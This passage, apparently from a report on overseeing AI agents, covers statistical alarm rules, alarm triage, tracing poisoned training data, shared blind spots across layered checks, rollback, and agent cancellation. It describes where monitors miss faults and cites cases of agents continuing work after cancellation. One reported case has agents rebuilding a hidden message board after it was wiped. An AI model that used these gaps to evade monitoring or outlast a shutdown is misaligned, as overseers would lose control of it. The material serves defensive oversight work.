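| Warnings | 9 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
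| Sₜ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

The alarm comes on day 12, although no single day looks alarming. The total also gives a rough date for the change, usually found by tracing back to the last time the total was zero. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes this rule and uses CUSUM to find suspicious text in prompts. Here the total was last zero on day 5, so the firm should look for something that changed between days 5 and 6.

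Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. The table gives approximate averages for normally distributed measurements with the same mean and spread. Real counts of warnings are slightly skewed, so false alarms would come somewhat more often than the table shows.

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay after a rise from 10 to 13 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 118 days | 6 days |
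| 12 | 336 days | 8 days |
| 15 | 930 days | 10 days |

Testing each day separately, at the false-alarm rate in the middle row, would take about 25 days to detect the same rise. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, provided the distributions before and after the change are both known. The firm can estimate the distribution before the change from past data but can only guess the one after it.

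### Tests that allow a look at any time

An ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If an engineer checks the results every day and stops at the first significant one, the real false-alarm rate is much higher than the stated one. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that stay valid however often someone checks the data and whenever they stop. The main tool is the e-process, which behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing is wrong.

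Suppose people at the firm examine randomly chosen agent-written changes, and the claim is that at most 10% have a flaw. The gambler starts with €1. Each flawed change multiplies the money by 2 and each sound one by 8/9. If exactly 10% are flawed, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect a profit. Ville's inequality gives the chance of a lucky run. If M is the gambler's money and the claim is true, then

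P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A gambler making fair bets can't turn €1 into €20 more than 5% of the time, because stopping at €20 would then give an average of more than €1, which fair bets don't allow. The firm can therefore check the total after every change and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If nine of the first 30 changes are flawed, the total is about 43, past the limit. If the true rate of flawed changes has doubled to 20%, an alarm takes about 70 changes on average.

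The multipliers in this example work best when the rate of bad outcomes is 20%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) spreads the starting money over many possible rates, so the firm doesn't have to guess the rate in advance. The outcomes don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of a bad one, given everything that came before, stays within the stated limit at every step.

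This condition is easy to break. If 20% of changes are flawed in the week before a release and 8% in other weeks, a limit of 10% based on the yearly average will be wrong in the week before a release, when alarms are most likely. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own monitor, whose baseline came from average behaviour, and doesn't claim the exact guarantee. The firm also has to fix the rule in advance. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality doesn't by itself permit changing the test or the later experiment partway through.

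A gambler who bets through a long healthy period loses nearly everything, and then takes a long time to recover when something goes wrong. Shin and colleagues solve this by raising the total to 1 before each bet if it has fallen lower, much as CUSUM keeps its total from falling below zero. The guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur, rather than the chance of ever raising one. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 observations apart on average. If the firm examined 50 changes a week, they would be at least 20 weeks apart on average, and the firm would detect a doubling of the flaw rate in about three weeks.

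*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) advises that a confirmed change may require suspending and rebuilding old guarantees. A firm that switches models should therefore measure a new baseline before relying on the alarm again. It should also compare that baseline with the old one, or it may accept a worse model as normal.

### Who reads the alarms

Most of the firm's alarms come from checks on single records and actions, which are so numerous that even accurate checks produce too many alarms. The poison scan described earlier flags about 10,200 records a week, which take 170 hours to read at one minute each. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% on 7,000,000 tool calls adds 7,000 false alarms, which take 583 hours at five minutes each. Reviewing both sets is full-time work for about 19 people.

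If the firm deletes the flagged records automatically, as suggested earlier, reading a random 500 of them takes about eight hours. The firm can't delete flagged tool calls in the same way, because they are part of somebody's work. But many of the alarms will have the same cause, such as one harmless script that an agent runs hundreds of times. Suppose grouping the alarms by agent, tool and rule leaves 1,000 groups, and that in 100 of these the action could move money, send data outside the firm or change permissions.

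| Method | Items read | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read every alarm | 7,000 | 583 |
| Read one alarm from each group | 1,000 | 83 |
| Read one from each of the 100 riskiest groups and from a random 90 of the rest | 190 | 16 |

Reading only a random sample of 90 of the 900 lower-risk groups leaves 810 unread. If 28 of the 900 were harmful, the sample would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Grouping can also hide an attack whose alarm looks routine, so the firm should vary which alarm it reads from each group.

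A second check can also reduce the load by examining the first one's alarms. If it wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms, 700 remain. However, if each check detects 90% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they detect only 81%, because both must flag an action before anyone sees it. A second check is therefore better suited to sorting alarms by urgency than to discarding them.

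### From a blocked action back to the data

Suppose the monitor blocks a reply that contains 40,000 customers' orders. This prevents that leak, but the faulty function is still in use, and the model that wrote it may be writing more faulty functions. The records from earlier checks let an investigator trace the fault back from the blocked reply.

| Step | Record that links them | What breaks the link |
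|---|---|---|
| Reply to order-lookup tool | Trace with the tool package's hash | A deleted trace or a missing hash |
| Tool to commit | Build attestation | A package that someone installed by hand |
| Commit to model and instructions | Authorship record | Pasted code, or a supplier that gives no exact version |
| Model to data batches | Lineage record and manifests | A supplier that keeps its training data private |

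The last step is the weakest, even when every record exists, because the lineage record doesn't identify which of perhaps millions of training examples caused the flaw. The investigator has to search them for code that builds queries the same way. A cluster of matches from new accounts would suggest poisoning, while matches throughout the data would suggest an ordinary bad coding habit.

The investigator can then follow the links forwards, from the suspicious batch to every model trained on it, the code those models wrote and the agents that use the code. Tracing forwards matters more than finding the original cause, because it identifies faults that haven't yet done harm.

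*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) traces faults forwards among agents while they run. It marks a piece of work as affected if the work used a faulty input after the fault appeared. An agent that read a schedule at nine is therefore unaffected by an error that entered the schedule at ten. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the system assumes it used everything it received, which is safe but can lead the system to mark a lot of healthy work as affected.

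Late records can also keep a system from stopping harmful actions in time. In a stress test with 63 sites, records reached Airlock's central program 52–91 seconds late. Under this kind of overload, Airlock prevented all further harmful actions in only one of 22 runs.

### Why layers don't simply multiply

If three checks each miss 10% of faults and err independently, only 0.1% of faults get past all three. If they all miss the same faults, the second and third checks catch nothing new, and 10% still get through.

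A small weakness shared by all three checks can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose each check still misses 10% of faults overall, but 5% of faults are invisible to all three and each check independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. About 50 out of 1,000 faults then get past all three, compared with one if the checks were fully independent. A fourth check with the same weakness would catch almost none of those 50.

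Checks are likely to share weaknesses when they use the same model, rules or task description. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, warns that different supervisors may rely on the same wrong information or overlook the same risks, so their agreement doesn't establish safety. Lu doesn't measure how often this happens, but results described earlier suggest that it varies a great deal. One code analyser found nothing that another had missed, while controls in the harness and the kernel checked entirely different actions.

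Many faults are also visible to only one layer of checks. A prompt injection arrives after the data and code checks have finished. A function that fails to verify ownership leaves no odd pattern in the training data, and each action that uses it may look normal. The chance of detecting such a fault depends only on the one check that can find it, however many others the firm runs.

The firm can measure the overlap by planting 200 known faults and recording which checks detect each one. If three checks each miss 20 of them independently, the chance that at least one fault gets past all three is about 18%. If ten faults get past all three, the firm should study what those ten have in common. It should then add a check that catches faults of that kind, even if another product has a better overall detection rate.

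### Quarantine, rollback and retraining

An alarm is weak evidence at first, so the initial response should be easy to reverse. The firm can automatically hold a data batch, pause an agent or switch off one tool, and let a person decide on longer-lasting measures. Xie's list of possible responses includes a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending a single feature.

Rolling back code is usually quick, but the previous version may contain old vulnerabilities, so the firm should scan it again first. Rolling back a hosted model may be impossible because, according to *AI Assurance*, suppliers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. The firm should therefore keep a second model tested and ready. Retraining makes sense only when the evidence points to particular data that the firm can remove.

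Rolling back an agent is harder because its emails and payments have already gone out, and the agent may send them again. Zhan and colleagues tested this with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, by returning a group of agents to a saved state from before a fault. The agents eventually finished their healthy work, but they repeated 111 tasks and 25 external actions.

The researchers also compared ways of stopping a fault after other agents had started using the faulty results. In the table, A2A is a protocol that agents use to exchange tasks.

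| Response | Runs with no harmful action after the alarm | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a saved state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: pause all affected work | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. The difference between the two Airlock methods in these runs could be due to chance, although selective blocking did clearly better when faults spread fast. Airlock's developers ran the comparison and assumed that the alarm correctly identifies the source of the fault, but a real investigation may begin with only a symptom, such as an odd payment.

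### Stopping an agent and what it started

A message that a task has been cancelled doesn't prove that the work has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that A2A guarantees only an attempt to cancel, and that MCP, the protocol between harnesses and tool servers, allows a task's status to be updated later. Other tasks the agent started may also still be running.

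*Nexus* (2026) tested cancellation with a program that wrote one record at each of twelve stages. The researchers requested cancellation after the third stage. When the program checked for cancellation before each write, it stopped there. Without this check, it completed all twelve stages and made eight or nine of its writes after the system had acknowledged the cancellation.

The problem seems to be widespread. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks and found that in each, at least one kind of tool could finish its work after the framework had reported the run cancelled. Timeouts sometimes had the same fault. One framework avoided the timeout fault by not allowing a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt.

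Lu recommends keeping a record of everything an agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. A separate program stops the agent by using this record to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. If another program is set to act when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, the firm has to disable that program first.

An independent check should then look for running processes, waiting tasks, access that still works, and saved instructions that could restart the activity. Zhan and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents had used a shared package repository as a message board. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository didn't end the activity, because newly started agents built another board within two days.

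Before restarting the mail agent, the firm should therefore test the repaired lookup function, clear any memory that contains other customers' orders, and confirm that the old access keys no longer work. Shutting down the agent can't retrieve orders already emailed to strangers, so the firm would still have to tell the affected customers.
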